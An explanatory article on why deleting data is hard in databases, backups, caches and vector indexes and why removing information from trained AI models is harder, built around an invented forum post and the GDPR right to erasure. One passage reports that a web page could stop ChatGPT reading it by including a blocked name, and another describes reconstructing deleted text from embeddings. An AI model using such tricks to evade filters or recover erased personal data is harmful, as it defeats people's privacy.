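# What decades of trouble with deleting stored data teach about removing information from AI models

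## What deletion means for stored records and for trained models

Deleting information from computer systems has long been a hard engineering problem, because engineers build storage systems to survive failures by keeping extra copies. It also became a pressing legal problem in 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect and gave people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases. Over the following years, companies trained AI models on vast amounts of text from the web, some of it personal. A trained model contains no list of its training documents, but it can sometimes reproduce passages from them. According to *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026), the legal right to erasure led to machine unlearning, the field that tries to remove information from trained models.

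### Why stored data outlives its deletion

Disks fail, so any sizable database keeps replicas, which are synchronized live copies on other machines. Replicas don't protect against mistakes, because if an administrator wipes the wrong table, the wipe spreads to them within seconds. Operators also keep backups, which are copies of the data from a single moment, so that they can restore what was lost. A machine may lose power halfway through a change, so the database first writes each change to a log, a chronological record of events, and uses it after a restart to finish or undo the work. Other logs record who requested which page and when. Caches, which are temporary copies kept close to users, exist mainly for speed, but they also keep a site readable when its main server is overloaded.

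The same property that makes each of these safeguards work also makes data harder to erase. A good backup, for example, is hard to edit. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepts in its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) that changing backups is not always advisable, since they protect data against incidents such as ransomware.

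Deletion is incomplete even on a single machine with no copies. One person may be reading a record when another deletes it, so many databases keep several versions of a record, with rules about who sees which, to give each reader a consistent view. A delete command marks the current version as expired. Later queries skip that version, but its bytes stay on the disk until a cleanup job frees the space and new data overwrites it. This is called logical deletion, and physical deletion happens only when nobody can recover the bytes. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (2026) places the two on a timeline and treats the interval between them as a risk in its own right. Some recent systems limit that interval with a stated deadline.

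Deleting a record can leave behind derived data, which is anything computed from the original, such as a search index, a monthly total, a guess about a customer's health, or a trained model. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich (2019), in *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality*, argue that deletion has to be "deep" as well as permanent, meaning that its effects must follow every dependency between pieces of data. Production systems mostly cannot do this because they keep no strong record of lineage, which is where each item came from and what was later derived from it. Careless removal can also break the remaining data, for instance by leaving references to a record that no longer exists. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich write that the mere request to erase data from caches and backups too gives engineers "immediate nightmares".

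### How training turns text into weights

A language model is a program that takes some text and estimates which word, or fragment of a word, comes next. Its estimates depend on its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, and which start out random. During training the program reads a passage, compares the model's estimates with the words that actually follow, and shifts the weights very slightly in the direction that would have made the right words likelier. In its simplest form, one step is

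θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇ℓ(x; θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, x for the passages in this step, and ℓ for the size of the model's error on them. ∇ℓ is the slope of that error with respect to each weight, and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. Training repeats this a huge number of times and produces a file of weights, with no copy of the text attached.

A single forum post slightly changes a great many weights, and each weight also reflects everything else in the training data. Subtracting the post's own changes afterwards does not remove its influence, because training computes each step from the weights that earlier steps left behind, so the post also slightly altered every later step. *Memory Undone* (Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) describes such traces as "entangled in billions of parameters", parameters being another word for weights. Models still store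 some passages closely enough that a user can extract them, which researchers call memorisation. How much of this happens varies between passages and between models.

Like stored records, models end up in many copies and versions. Developers save checkpoints, copies of the weights at intervals during training, so that they do not lose weeks of computing in a crash. They make fine-tunes by training an existing model further on new data. In distillation, they train a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, and the student can do this without ever seeing the teacher's training text. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

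Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. Researchers usually judge the result against a second model, retrained from scratch without those examples (the forget set). *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict version of this standard, in which the altered weights must follow the same probability distribution as retrained ones. Matching a retrained model's answers to a finite list of questions is not enough. Retraining meets the standard by definition but requires a whole training run, so researchers are looking for methods that need less compute. The standard also assumes that somebody can identify which training examples to leave out. Xu and colleagues point out that often nobody can, because a fact may have reached the model through records that no one has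 identified.

### One post in nine places

In an invented case, a patient posts under her first name on a support forum for people with epilepsy. She mentions her town, her medication and a seizure she has hidden from her employer. Three years later she asks the forum to delete the post. By then the post, or something made from it, is in nine places.

1. The forum's database, which holds the original along with a search index built from it.
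2. The replicas, on two machines in another city.
3. The backups, one for each night of the past several months.
4. The caches: the forum's own, those of the delivery network that speeds up its pages, and those in readers' browsers.
5. A web crawl, a mass download of public pages that an outside organisation offers to anyone who wants it.
6. A training set, which an AI developer has filtered and cleaned from the crawl and mixed with other text.
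7. A model trained on that set, with its checkpoints and fine-tunes.
8. A student model, which a second company has trained on the first model's answers.
9. A chat log. Somebody asked a chatbot about the medication, the reply contained details from the post, and the provider stored the conversation.

The forum runs most of places 1 to 4. The organisations behind the other five have never dealt with the patient and probably do not know that she exists. Every place stores her words, or something close to them, except the two models, which contain only weights. The chat log is one example of a wider group of stores. Chatbots now search documents, keep memories of their users and call other programs, and Xu and colleagues list the places where information can survive as a result: document collections and their indexes, long-term memories, caches, and records of past actions. Any of these can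 feed the post back into a system whose model no longer contains it.

### What the right to erasure requires

Article 17 of the GDPR, or in full *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must erase a person's data "without undue delay" on any of six grounds:

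- it no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for;
- the person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis;
- the person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue (an objection to direct marketing always succeeds);
- the processing was unlawful;
- another law requires erasure;
- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

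The controller has one month to respond and can extend that by two more.

The patient has an easy case against the forum if it relied on her consent, because she can withdraw it. The AI developer never asked for her consent. *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, explains that developers often rely instead on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires weighing the company's interests against those of the people concerned. Her most direct route against the developer is to object, but it may reply that its own reasons prevail. She could also argue that the processing was unlawful from the start, because the GDPR prohibits the processing of health data outside narrow exceptions. *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), from the privacy blog ztfr.eu, says that on a strict reading, this argument would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful.

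A controller can refuse to erase data it needs for one of five purposes: freedom of expression and information; a legal obligation or public task; public health; archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair; and legal claims. A newspaper that had quoted the post might rely on freedom of expression, and a company facing a lawsuit might rely on the exception for legal claims.

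The regulation addresses copies held by others, but only weakly. Since the forum made the post public, it must take "reasonable steps", given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the patient wants links and copies erased. Under Article 19 it must also notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. These duties require the forum to pass on a message but give it no power over the crawl or anything after it, and the forum may not know who downloaded its pages.

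*Towards the Augmented Pathologist* (2017), which considers the GDPR's effect on medical AI, pointed out before the regulation took effect that it never defines "deletion", Article 17 included, and that ordinary database deletion leaves the data on the disk. A pending amendment would clarify a little of this for AI. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states' governments had agreed on a negotiating position. KIberblick reports that, under this position, a company that finds stray health data in its training data would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This is not yet law, and negotiations will begin only after the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027. ztfr.eu criticized the earlier drafts for offering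 little guidance on how to erase sensitive data from a model already trained on them.

### Three aims under one word

Much of the confusion about deletion comes from using one word for three aims. The first is to physically remove the stored data. The second is to make the information impossible to recover, whatever is still on the disk. The third is to remove the data's influence, so that nothing computed from the data remains.

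Deletion can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. If the forum encrypts the post and later destroys the only key, the bytes remain but nobody can read them. If it erases every copy of the post but keeps a table showing that one member in her town takes her medication, an acquaintance can still work out the rest. A chatbot provider may install a filter that blocks any answer about her. Xu and colleagues call this behavioural suppression, and it makes the information irretrievable only as long as nobody gets round the filter.

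Theorists disagree about how much of deleted data's influence must be removed. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) requires a server that erases a file to also remove whatever in its other data depends on that file, because the server could otherwise still hold information about it. The basic definition forbids sharing data with outsiders, because the server could not honour a later request to delete what it had shared. A public forum would violate this as soon as anyone posted, and the paper offers a looser version for collectors that pass deletion requests on. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) sets a requirement that a forum could plausibly meet. After a request, the controller's behaviour and internal state must no longer depend on the person's data, except through effects the data have already had on other people.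 The forum could keep a reply that another member wrote after reading the post. But the exception is broad enough that, read literally, it might also cover the student model, since the patient's post has already affected the second company by the time she complains.

Removing one person's influence can also expose someone else's data. Suppose the forum publishes the median age of its members, who are 20, 31, 44, 58 and 63. An attacker registers two fake members aged 0, and the median becomes 31. He then has both accounts deleted, the forum correctly recalculates, and the median becomes 44. He now knows two members' real ages. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* proves that attacks of this kind can reveal much more. For some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct nearly all the training data under any unlearning method that meets a standard perfect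 retraining would satisfy. Comparison with a retrained model is therefore a good test of whether influence has been removed, but a poor test of privacy in general. *Machine Unlearning* (2023) takes a compatible legal view. It says unlearning is neither necessary nor sufficient for the right to be forgotten, because a company can retrain instead, and someone must verify the result either way.

### When a storage problem carries over to AI

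A post can resurface after the forum deletes it from a disk or after the developer announces its removal from a model. Both cases look like logical deletion without physical deletion, but the causes differ. A technician can recover the post from the disk because cleanup was postponed. The record has an address, and overwriting that address removes it. A user can get the model to recite the post even though the weights contain no separate record of it. The post's influence is spread across numbers that also carry everything else the model can do, so overwriting them would destroy that as well.

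A storage problem carries over to AI only if its cause, and not just its symptom, exists there, because a storage engineer's remedy works on the cause. One such problem is the gap between logical and physical deletion: when a company deletes a file, its bytes may stay on the disk. This applies fully to the crawl, the training set and the chat log, which are ordinary files and database records. It also applies to a model as a whole, because the weights are stored in a file, but not to a single post inside the model.

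## Finding every copy and everything computed from it

To erase the epilepsy patient's post, the forum needs a record of everything else it stored because of that post: the photo she attached, the replies underneath, and the alerts it sent to her followers. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* treats this record-keeping as implicit in any duty to delete, since a company cannot delete data it cannot find. The most detailed evidence on how well engineers keep such records comes from Facebook.

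### Declaring in advance what to delete

Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues (2020), in *DELF*, describe the deletion system that Facebook built for its social networks. The company had tens of thousands of types of data in several kinds of database, and none of its main databases checked whether a link to a record on another machine still led anywhere. DELF treats the data as objects, such as accounts, photos and comments, with links between them. A developer who creates a new type of link must state what happens to the object at the far end when someone deletes the object at the near end. There are three options:

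- Shallow: DELF deletes only the link. Deleting a photo should not delete the account of the person who posted it.
- Deep: DELF deletes the object at the far end too. Deleting an account should delete the photos its owner posted.
- Reference-counted: DELF deletes the object at the far end once nothing else links to it. This would suit an image file that several posts share.

Deletion always removes the link itself, because a leftover link is also information. For example, a link from an account to a deleted video still shows who watched it.

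If a developer marks a link shallow when it should be deep, the system keeps data that the user believes is gone. The opposite mistake lets people delete things that aren't theirs. In October 2019, Instagram developers reused a deep link meant for photos posted in a discussion thread for photos that people shared from elsewhere. Anyone who shared a photo and then deleted the new thread also deleted the original. Users deleted about 17,000 photos this way, including some very popular ones, and engineers had to restore them from DELF's recovery logs.

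Cohn-Gordon and colleagues measured how often developers handle deletion without a reminder. Between April and July 2019, 40 Instagram developers created 70 new link types in a category for which DELF did not yet require them to address deletion. The developers handled it for 14 of the 70, or 20%. Forgetting is hard to notice because the feature still works, no error appears, and the disks have plenty of room.

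A second measurement covered developers whom DELF did force to choose. A privacy engineer reviewed 334 of their choices from four days in June 2019 and found 326 correct, or 97.6%. Comparing the two figures suggests that developers go wrong mostly by forgetting to decide, rather than by deciding incorrectly. The difference between the figures is not the size of DELF's effect, because they come from different groups and measure different things. Even with this low error rate, developers at Facebook made roughly two wrong choices a day.

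DELF therefore checks the developers' choices, starting with a static check before a new data type goes live. This check follows the deep links from objects that users can delete directly or that expire by themselves, and rejects any type it cannot reach, since no user action would ever delete data of that type. Of 151 object types that developers created in January 2020, 62.2% failed this check at some point, and the developers fixed all of them. The dynamic checks use live data. For example, if a link and the object it points to always appear at the same moment, the object probably belongs to whatever links to it, so DELF suggests deep. If many objects link to the same target, it suggests shallow. Judged against the developers' own choices, these rules identified the right choice for 74.8% of a sample of 4,000 link types, and 95.0% of the suggestions they made were right.

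Over about a year, DELF also found 3,266 cases in which developers had not handled a link's deletion at all. Most came from hand-written deletion code that nobody had updated when the product changed. During internal testing, DELF caught one that would have kept the private messages of people who deleted their accounts on Facebook's dating service.

Other developers overlook the same things. In *"Sorry for bugging you so much." Exploring Developers' Behavior Towards Privacy-Compliant Implementation* (2025), researchers gave developers a user's deletion request to carry out. Nineteen knew they also had to remove dependent data. Ten mentioned the backups, but only two did anything about them.

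DELF works only on databases with an index, where a program can look up one record and delete it. It leaves out data warehouses, the huge stores of logs that companies file by date and process in bulk for analytics and machine learning. Finding one person's rows there may mean reading everything. So Facebook's best-tested deletion system did not cover the warehouses its training data came from.

### When nobody has a map

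In 2021, privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising division wrote in an internal memo that the company did not have enough control over how its systems used data to promise regulators that it would not use a given kind of data for a given purpose. They compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake and asked, "How do you put that ink back in the bottle?" The technology site Motherboard obtained the memo and published it in 2022. A spokesperson replied that the memo did not describe Facebook's "extensive processes and controls" and that it was inaccurate to read it as proof of non-compliance. But company representatives told Motherboard that Facebook did not yet have technical control over every piece of data.

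The memo was mainly about restricting how the company used data, and DELF was already deleting billions of objects a day. But a company has to know what data it holds and where, whether it wants to restrict the data's use or delete it. In March 2022, a court-appointed expert in a lawsuit over the Cambridge Analytica scandal asked two Facebook engineers what personal data some 55 internal systems held. The Intercept reported that Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, did not believe any single person could answer. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said this was no surprise.

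Meta had a point, because no one person understands all of any large system, and Zarashaw had said that a significant team effort might produce an answer. But a company can't assemble such a team for every erasure request. His answer to a separate question about derived data is more worrying. He said "I don't know" when asked how one could find out which systems held data that machines had inferred about users.

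Meta has since mapped much of where its data are stored and how they move. Meta (2025) reports that it took several years to list and label its millions of data stores before it could trace the flows between them. Its tools analyse program code and sample live requests, comparing what enters a system with what comes out. They register a match if "Buddhist" goes in and a longer record containing "Buddhist" comes out, but not if a list of two religions goes in and the number 2 comes out. In the second case, a person may have to decide whether the data are related.

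Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes extending the map to AI by connecting warehouse tables to training jobs, and training jobs to the checkpoints they produce. Jha and Aydin's *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* describes a graph at Meta with billions of links across AI, warehouse and web systems. Meta can now find out which models it trained on a table containing someone's data, which its engineers would have struggled to do in 2022. But the links only go as far as the model as a whole, so Meta can use them to identify which models to retrain or withdraw, but not to determine how one row of the table affected the weights.

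### Working out a deleted value from what remains

Suppose the forum finds every record that refers to the patient. Many databases can then perform a cascading delete, which means that when a program deletes a member, the database also deletes the posts and messages that point to her. A monthly total doesn't point to individual members, so the forum has to recompute it, and the old figure still includes her until it does. Neither step prevents someone from working out a deleted value from data that legitimately stays.

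Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies*, set a standard for this case. After a deletion, nobody should be able to infer more about the value from the database than they could have inferred just before it went in. Slightly simplified, for a value c,

dep(c, after deletion) ⊆ dep(c, at insertion)

where dep is the set of known dependencies through which someone could infer c from other data. Their example is a customer record with a name, a city and a telephone area code.

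1. The record starts with only the name Alice.
2. Alice adds her area code, 949. Nothing else in the record hints at it.
3. She adds her city, Irvine, where the only area codes are 714 and 949.
4. She deletes the area code. Anyone who sees "Irvine" now knows that it was one of two numbers.

Nobody could have narrowed the area code to two possibilities at step 2, so the database must delete the city as well. If Alice had entered the city first, it would already have narrowed the area code to two possibilities when she added the code, and the database could keep the city.

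This dependence on order keeps the number of extra deletions low. Across five datasets, Chakraborty and colleagues had to delete an average of 0.29 to 17.63 extra values per request. On four of the five, deleting everything connected to the value would have removed between 722 and 1,022. But the standard permits some deletions that most people would find useless. If the patient's profile listed her epilepsy medication before she added her diagnosis, the forum could delete the diagnosis and keep the medication, even though anyone could guess the diagnosis from it. The defence is that deletion should undo what storing the value revealed, and the medication had already revealed the diagnosis.

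Deleting related data to protect a deleted value can also reveal information about it. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* describes a company that deletes one employee's salary band while two colleagues with the same team, title, level and manager still show band B4. The company could blank out her team and title too, to make her band harder to infer. But if team and title predict pay only from band B3 upwards, the company would have reason to blank them only for someone in those bands, so the blanks suggest that she earned at least B3.

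All of this requires a list of dependencies. Chakraborty and colleagues used between three and eleven rules per dataset, some written by hand and others taken from the database's design or discovered by software. They leave the extension to trained models as an open problem, and it looks hard. A model learns a vast number of statistical connections from its training data, and nobody has or could write a list of them. It could learn from other patients' posts that people who take a certain drug usually have epilepsy, then apply this to someone whose diagnosis it never saw. Because the existing remedy depends on such a list, the storage problem of inferring deleted data from what remains gets worse with AI. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* also points out that new data or an updated model may make a deleted value easier to predict, so a deletion that was adequate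 one year might fail the next.

### From a person's name to a forget set

Machine unlearning methods need a forget set, which researchers usually choose as part of the experiment. But a developer who receives a letter from the patient has only her name and perhaps a link to the post.

The developer loses the link between an author and their documents while preparing the training data. The developer's software first tokenises each document, turning it into a series of numbers that stand for words or fragments of words. It then packs the documents end to end into large binary files. Common tools record where each document begins and ends, but discard the author's name.

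*OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents a tool that preserves the connection between training records and their sources. The developer adds one command where the software writes a training record to disk. OriginBlame computes a hash of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, and stores it with a reference to the source document and that document's authors. When an author withdraws, the tool traces these references back from the author to list every affected record. For packed files, it stores the length of each document in order. If the first three documents have 120, 80 and 200 tokens, it can calculate that the third occupies positions 201 to 400.

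Xue tested OriginBlame on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia with 482,543 contributors. Looking up one author's records took less than a tenth of a second. Xue also used 10,000 records to compare deleting only a withdrawing author's records with deleting the whole dataset, as a developer without any tracking would have to. Deleting everything removes 101 times as much as necessary for a contributor to 99 records, but only 1.3 times as much for a bot that had edited 7,953 of them. These figures are the two ends of a range, and each measures the unnecessary deletion that OriginBlame avoids for a different author, although the paper's abstract presents them as a reduction from 101 to 1.3.

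The comparison also makes the tool look slightly better than it is, because it counts every page an author edited as that author's record. All the pages of the four contributors tested had other authors too, so honouring one person's request would delete other people's work. Xue could separate contributors better on Linux source code, where the version history records who wrote each line. In a sample of 1,000 files, deleting every file that Linus Torvalds had edited would have removed nine times as many lines as he wrote.

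Xue then tried the forget sets on a small language model trained on questions and answers from 10,000 of the pages. One unlearning method did less damage to the model's other knowledge with OriginBlame's selections than with random selections of the same size. After unlearning, the model could still complete between 50% and 88% of the answers it was supposed to forget, compared with 76% before. Xue ran each setting only once, and suggests that the unlearning may have been too weak or that the model may also have learned the answers from records outside the forget sets. Xue notes that facts contributed by many people are harder to suppress.

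OriginBlame cannot reconstruct authorship for datasets that already exist, including the training sets behind today's models. It also relies on the source to identify the author. Wikipedia and software projects record authorship carefully, but a crawled forum page may show only a first name. To delete people's data precisely, a developer must also keep a register of who wrote what, which is an awkward trade-off. Xue suggests storing only fingerprints of contributors' identities in the tool and keeping the encrypted names elsewhere.

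Another approach starts from the model's behaviour and works back to the training records. D'Angelo, Gullo and Stilo, whose 2025 work Xue discusses, call this task forget-set identification. The developer supplies examples of behaviour that should change and examples that should stay the same, and an algorithm estimates which training records to remove to get that result. This needs no authorship records, but it does need access to the model and a lot of computation to calculate each record's influence. Because it looks for the records behind a certain behaviour rather than everything one person wrote, it may include strangers' posts and miss some of the patient's own.

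### Quotations, copies and paraphrases

Even a perfect register of authors would miss much of what the patient wants removed. Suppose her post included the sentence "I had a seizure at work and told my boss it was low blood sugar." Another member quotes it in a reply. A second website copies the post with different punctuation and an advertisement in the middle. A blogger retells the story in new words, mentioning her first name and her town. All of these end up in the same training set, and each search method finds a different part of it:

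| Text in the training set | Search by author | Search by exact hash | Search for shared passages | Search by similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her post | Yes, if the data still name her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The reply that quotes her | No | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| The altered copy | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| The blogger's retelling | No | No | No | Perhaps, along with other patients' stories |

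An author search misses the last three because somebody else published them. It also doesn't match the scope of the right to erasure, which covers information about a person, whoever wrote it. The search could return her harmless remarks about the weather and miss the sentence she most wants deleted because another member posted it.

Searching by meaning comes closest to what she needs, and OriginBlame uses a form of it to reconnect records edited after tracking began. In Xue's test, which edited, deleted and inserted lines, exact hashes recovered 85–87% of the connections, and comparing meanings raised this to 96–98%. But the edited lines differed from the originals only by random changes to a tenth of their letters, so they resembled the altered copy much more than the blogger's retelling. Meta's lineage tools have a similar limit. They can detect a value that a system copies whole or embeds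 in a longer text, but not one that it has transformed.

A developer could loosen the threshold until the search finds the retelling. The search would then also return posts by other people who hid a seizure from an employer, and someone would have to read them to decide which were about her. This is tedious but possible for one request. With thousands of requests and a training set of billions of documents, the developer would probably have to let another model decide, and that model would also make errors.

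Duplicates cause trouble even in an AI system that deletes perfectly. *Lightfoot* (2026) describes a store of documents for chatbots to consult, which splits texts into chunks and records which chunks each fact came from. Removing a document removes its chunks from those records, and a fact is deleted when it has no chunks left, much as with DELF's reference-counted links. Unlike a model's weights, the store's contents then depend only on which chunks remain, not the order in which they arrived. But if the store also contains the blogger's retelling, the patient's secret remains after her post is exactly deleted, because the retelling is still a source for it.

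## Deletion markers, replicas and records that come back

Deleting the epilepsy patient's post can be difficult even in the forum's own database, where the forum controls the machines and knows where the post is. The database keeps a copy on each of three machines, and they are not always all running.

Suppose the forum uses Cassandra, an open-source database that spreads data over many machines, and that a delete command simply erased the record. One of the three machines holding a post is down when the command arrives, so only the other two erase it. When the third returns, the database runs a repair, which compares the copies and fills in whatever is missing. The repair finds the post on only one machine. A new post that had reached only one machine before a fault would look the same, so the repair copies the deleted post back to the other two. Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones* calls such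 a record a zombie.

To prevent this, Cassandra records a deletion by writing a tombstone, a marker with the time of the deletion. Queries ignore any value older than the marker. When the third machine returns, the repair finds the old post there and newer tombstones on the other two, so it copies the tombstone to the third machine.

Tombstones would fill the disks if Cassandra kept them forever. It keeps each one for a grace period, by default 864,000 seconds, or ten days. A twelve-day outage is too long for this:

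- Day 0: The third machine fails. An hour later the forum deletes the post, and the other two machines store tombstones.
- Day 10: The tombstones expire. When the two machines next merge their files, they drop both the post and its tombstone.
- Day 12: A technician restarts the third machine, which still has the post and never received a tombstone. The repair copies the post to the other two.

By now the forum may have told the patient that her post is gone. IBM has a troubleshooting page for deleted data that comes back, *Data Resurrection in DSE and Cassandra*, so presumably customers run into this problem.

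DataStax's *How is data deleted?* advises operators to repair a machine after it recovers, and to repair every table once per grace period. A repair on day 9 copies the tombstone to the machine that missed the deletion. By day 12 the other machines have discarded the tombstone, so a repair copies the deleted post back to them. A longer grace period would cover longer outages but leave more tombstones on the disks. Each tombstone includes the key of the deleted record, which could be a username.

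### Old values in files that nobody edits

Merging files, as the two machines did after day 10, can take a long time. Cassandra and many other databases use log-structured storage, which means they do not edit a data file after writing it. New records collect in a memory buffer, which the database writes to disk as a sorted file when it fills up. As files accumulate, the database merges them into larger files on the level below, and each level typically holds ten times as much as the one above. A deleted value may be in a large, old file on the bottom level while its tombstone is in a small, new file at the top. Every older version is certain to be gone only once merges have carried the tombstone down to the last level.

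New data drives these merges, so a busy database finishes its deletions sooner than a quiet one. Sarkar, Papon and colleagues (2020), in *Lethe*, estimate how the worst-case delay grows. For one common way of merging, it is roughly

delay ≈ T^(L−1) · b / I

where T is the size ratio between levels, L the number of levels on disk, b the number of records that fit in the memory buffer, and I the number of new records per second. Their reference values (T = 10, L = 3, b = 2,048, I = 1,024) give 200 seconds. At one new record per second the delay would be more than two days, and a fourth level would raise it to about 24. Some patterns of use have no limit at all. If people mostly change recent records, merges keep happening near the top and the tombstone may never reach the bottom.

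Companies that need to limit how long deleted data remains force a merge of the entire database every 7, 30 or 60 days, which holds up reads and writes while it runs. The storage engine Lethe instead lets the operator set a deadline for each deletion and divides that time among the levels. With a deadline of 30 days and three levels above the last one, a file containing tombstones may wait about 6.5 hours on the first level, 2.7 days on the second and 27 days on the third. When the time for a level runs out, Lethe merges the file into the next level, even if the current one still has room.

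Sarkar and colleagues compared Lethe with RocksDB, the widely used engine on which they built it. They set the deadline at half the length of the experiment. At the end, about 40% of the tombstones in RocksDB were in files older than the deadline, while Lethe had none in files that old. Lethe rewrote 4–25% more existing data than RocksDB. Much of the extra writing came early, and because early cleanup left less to rewrite later, the gap narrowed. In one run with a one-minute deadline, Lethe had written 1.4 times as much as RocksDB at the first measurement but only 0.7% more by the end. Reads were 1.17 to 1.4 times faster in Lethe because queries no longer had to skip dead records.

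These were synthetic workloads, mostly of about a gigabyte, on a single server. Even so, they suggest that physical deletion is slow largely because designers have put other goals first. But Lethe does not solve the problem of the third machine, and discarding tombstones sooner would make it worse. A database with replicas would have to remove the value early and keep the tombstone until every machine had received it.

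### Photos that reappeared on iPhones

In May 2024, some iPhone users installed iOS 17.5 and found photos in their library that they had deleted years before. Apple soon released an update and said in its notes that the cause was a rare case of database corruption, according to MacTrast's *Apple Explains Why iOS 17.5 Bug Resurrected Deleted Photos* (2024). MacDailyNews' *This is why deleted iPhone photos returned to some iOS 17.5 users* (2024) reports that Apple later explained that the phone had flagged the photos for deletion without fully deleting the files. Apple also said the photos had not come from its cloud photo service, but that backups and transfers could have carried them from an old phone to a new one.

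AppleInsider's *iOS resurrected photo bug fixed with iOS 17.5.1 detailed by Apple* adds that a phone marks a deleted photo's storage as available without immediately erasing it. That can't explain the photos that moved to new phones, because a transfer copies files but not free space. Those photos must have been intact files that were missing from the library's list.

The cause therefore differs from Cassandra's, where a deletion marker expires. The phone's database no longer listed files that were still on the disk. The remedy is to compare the database with the files on the disk, and Apple now does something like this. Apple's *About the Recovered album in Photos* describes an album, new in iOS 18, of pictures that are on the device but not in the library. The owner can restore them or delete them permanently.

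### Blocking a name in a chatbot

In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that certain names made it stop with an error message. 404 Media reported that typing "David Mayer" anywhere in a conversation ended the chat, and that asking ChatGPT to read the name backwards also triggered the error. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, listed five more names and noted that many of these people had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. One of them, Guido Scorza, had posted that he filed a GDPR erasure request. ZME Science mentions the request as a possible reason for the block but calls this far from confirmed. OpenAI soon lifted the block on David Mayer, but *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, in The Independent, reported that other names still caused the error.

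Willison points out that the block affected only the consumer apps. Programmers who used OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for other software, got the names without trouble. This is the clearest sign that the company had put a filter between the model and the public, and that whatever the weights contained about these people was still there.

The name filter differs from a tombstone, although it looks like logical deletion and a chatbot company might be tempted to describe it that way. A tombstone refers to one record, applies to every query, and normally leads to physical deletion when the files merge. The filter covered only one route to the model, and no later cleanup would complete the deletion. Lethe's remedy, a deadline for the merge, doesn't apply here because there is no merge.

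The filter also affected other people who shared a blocked name. An Ars Technica report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database (2024), gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. It adds that a website could keep ChatGPT from reading a page by putting a blocked name in the text. Such a filter would not help the epilepsy patient, because she posted under her first name and no company is going to block everyone who has it.

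Filters do have one advantage over deletion. ChatGPT had made up stories about Brian Hood, an Australian mayor on the list. In such a case there may be no training record to delete, but a filter can still stop the false answer.

### Search indexes that keep deleted entries

Chatbots that consult documents usually find them with a vector index. Software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. In the most common design, the index links each embedding to some of its nearest neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the embedding closest to the question's.

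Removing an embedding can therefore break the path to others. According to *MERIT* (2026), which proposes a faster deletion method, finding every link to the deleted entry also takes a lot of time or storage. The software must either search the index for these links or store every link in both directions, which doubles the space that links take up. Many systems just mark the entry as deleted and leave it in place, and as these entries build up, searches become slower and less accurate.

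*ANNLib* (2026), a software framework for such indexes, deletes in two steps, following an earlier system called FreshDiskANN. It first marks the entry with a tombstone. A later consolidation step removes the marked entries and reconnects their neighbours. Log-structured storage has the same problem for the same reason. Editing the structure in place takes too much work, so the software postpones it. An operator could set a deadline for consolidation, just as Lethe sets one for merges.

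Without such a deadline, the deleted entries can stay as long as the index file exists. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, put 5,000 Wikipedia passages into the vector database ChromaDB and deleted 500 of them. The database returned nothing when they requested a deleted entry, but they could still read all 500 embeddings, practically unchanged, from the index file. The index they tested in FAISS, a search library, had no delete function. They could not read the files of a third system, Weaviate, but its disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletions, which suggests it kept the embeddings too.

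A program called Vec2Text can partly reconstruct a passage from its embedding. It recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive care notes until Chakraborttii and colleagues trained it further on medical text. Their best version then did about as well on the notes as the original had on Wikipedia. An attacker would need access to the stored files, which an ordinary user of the chatbot doesn't have.

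The marked entries can also affect what ordinary users see, because searches still pass through them. In a separate test, 95% of result sets differed between an index with marked entries and one without them. The rate in everyday use is probably far lower, because the test queries were right next to the deleted entries.

### Asking an assistant to forget

Some AI assistants also keep memories of their users, such as saved facts, summaries and old conversations, and look them up when they answer. Users often ask in the chat for something to be deleted. The assistant then has to turn an ordinary sentence into a delete command, a step databases don't have.

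Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested six memory systems on 50 invented dialogues containing 135 requests to forget something. They also ran each dialogue without the requests, so a system got no credit for forgetting a fact it had never stored. No system passed on more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). The test was strict, because one wrong answer about an unrelated fact in the same dialogue meant failure. But even on direct questions about the facts users wanted forgotten, the best memory system scored only 41%.

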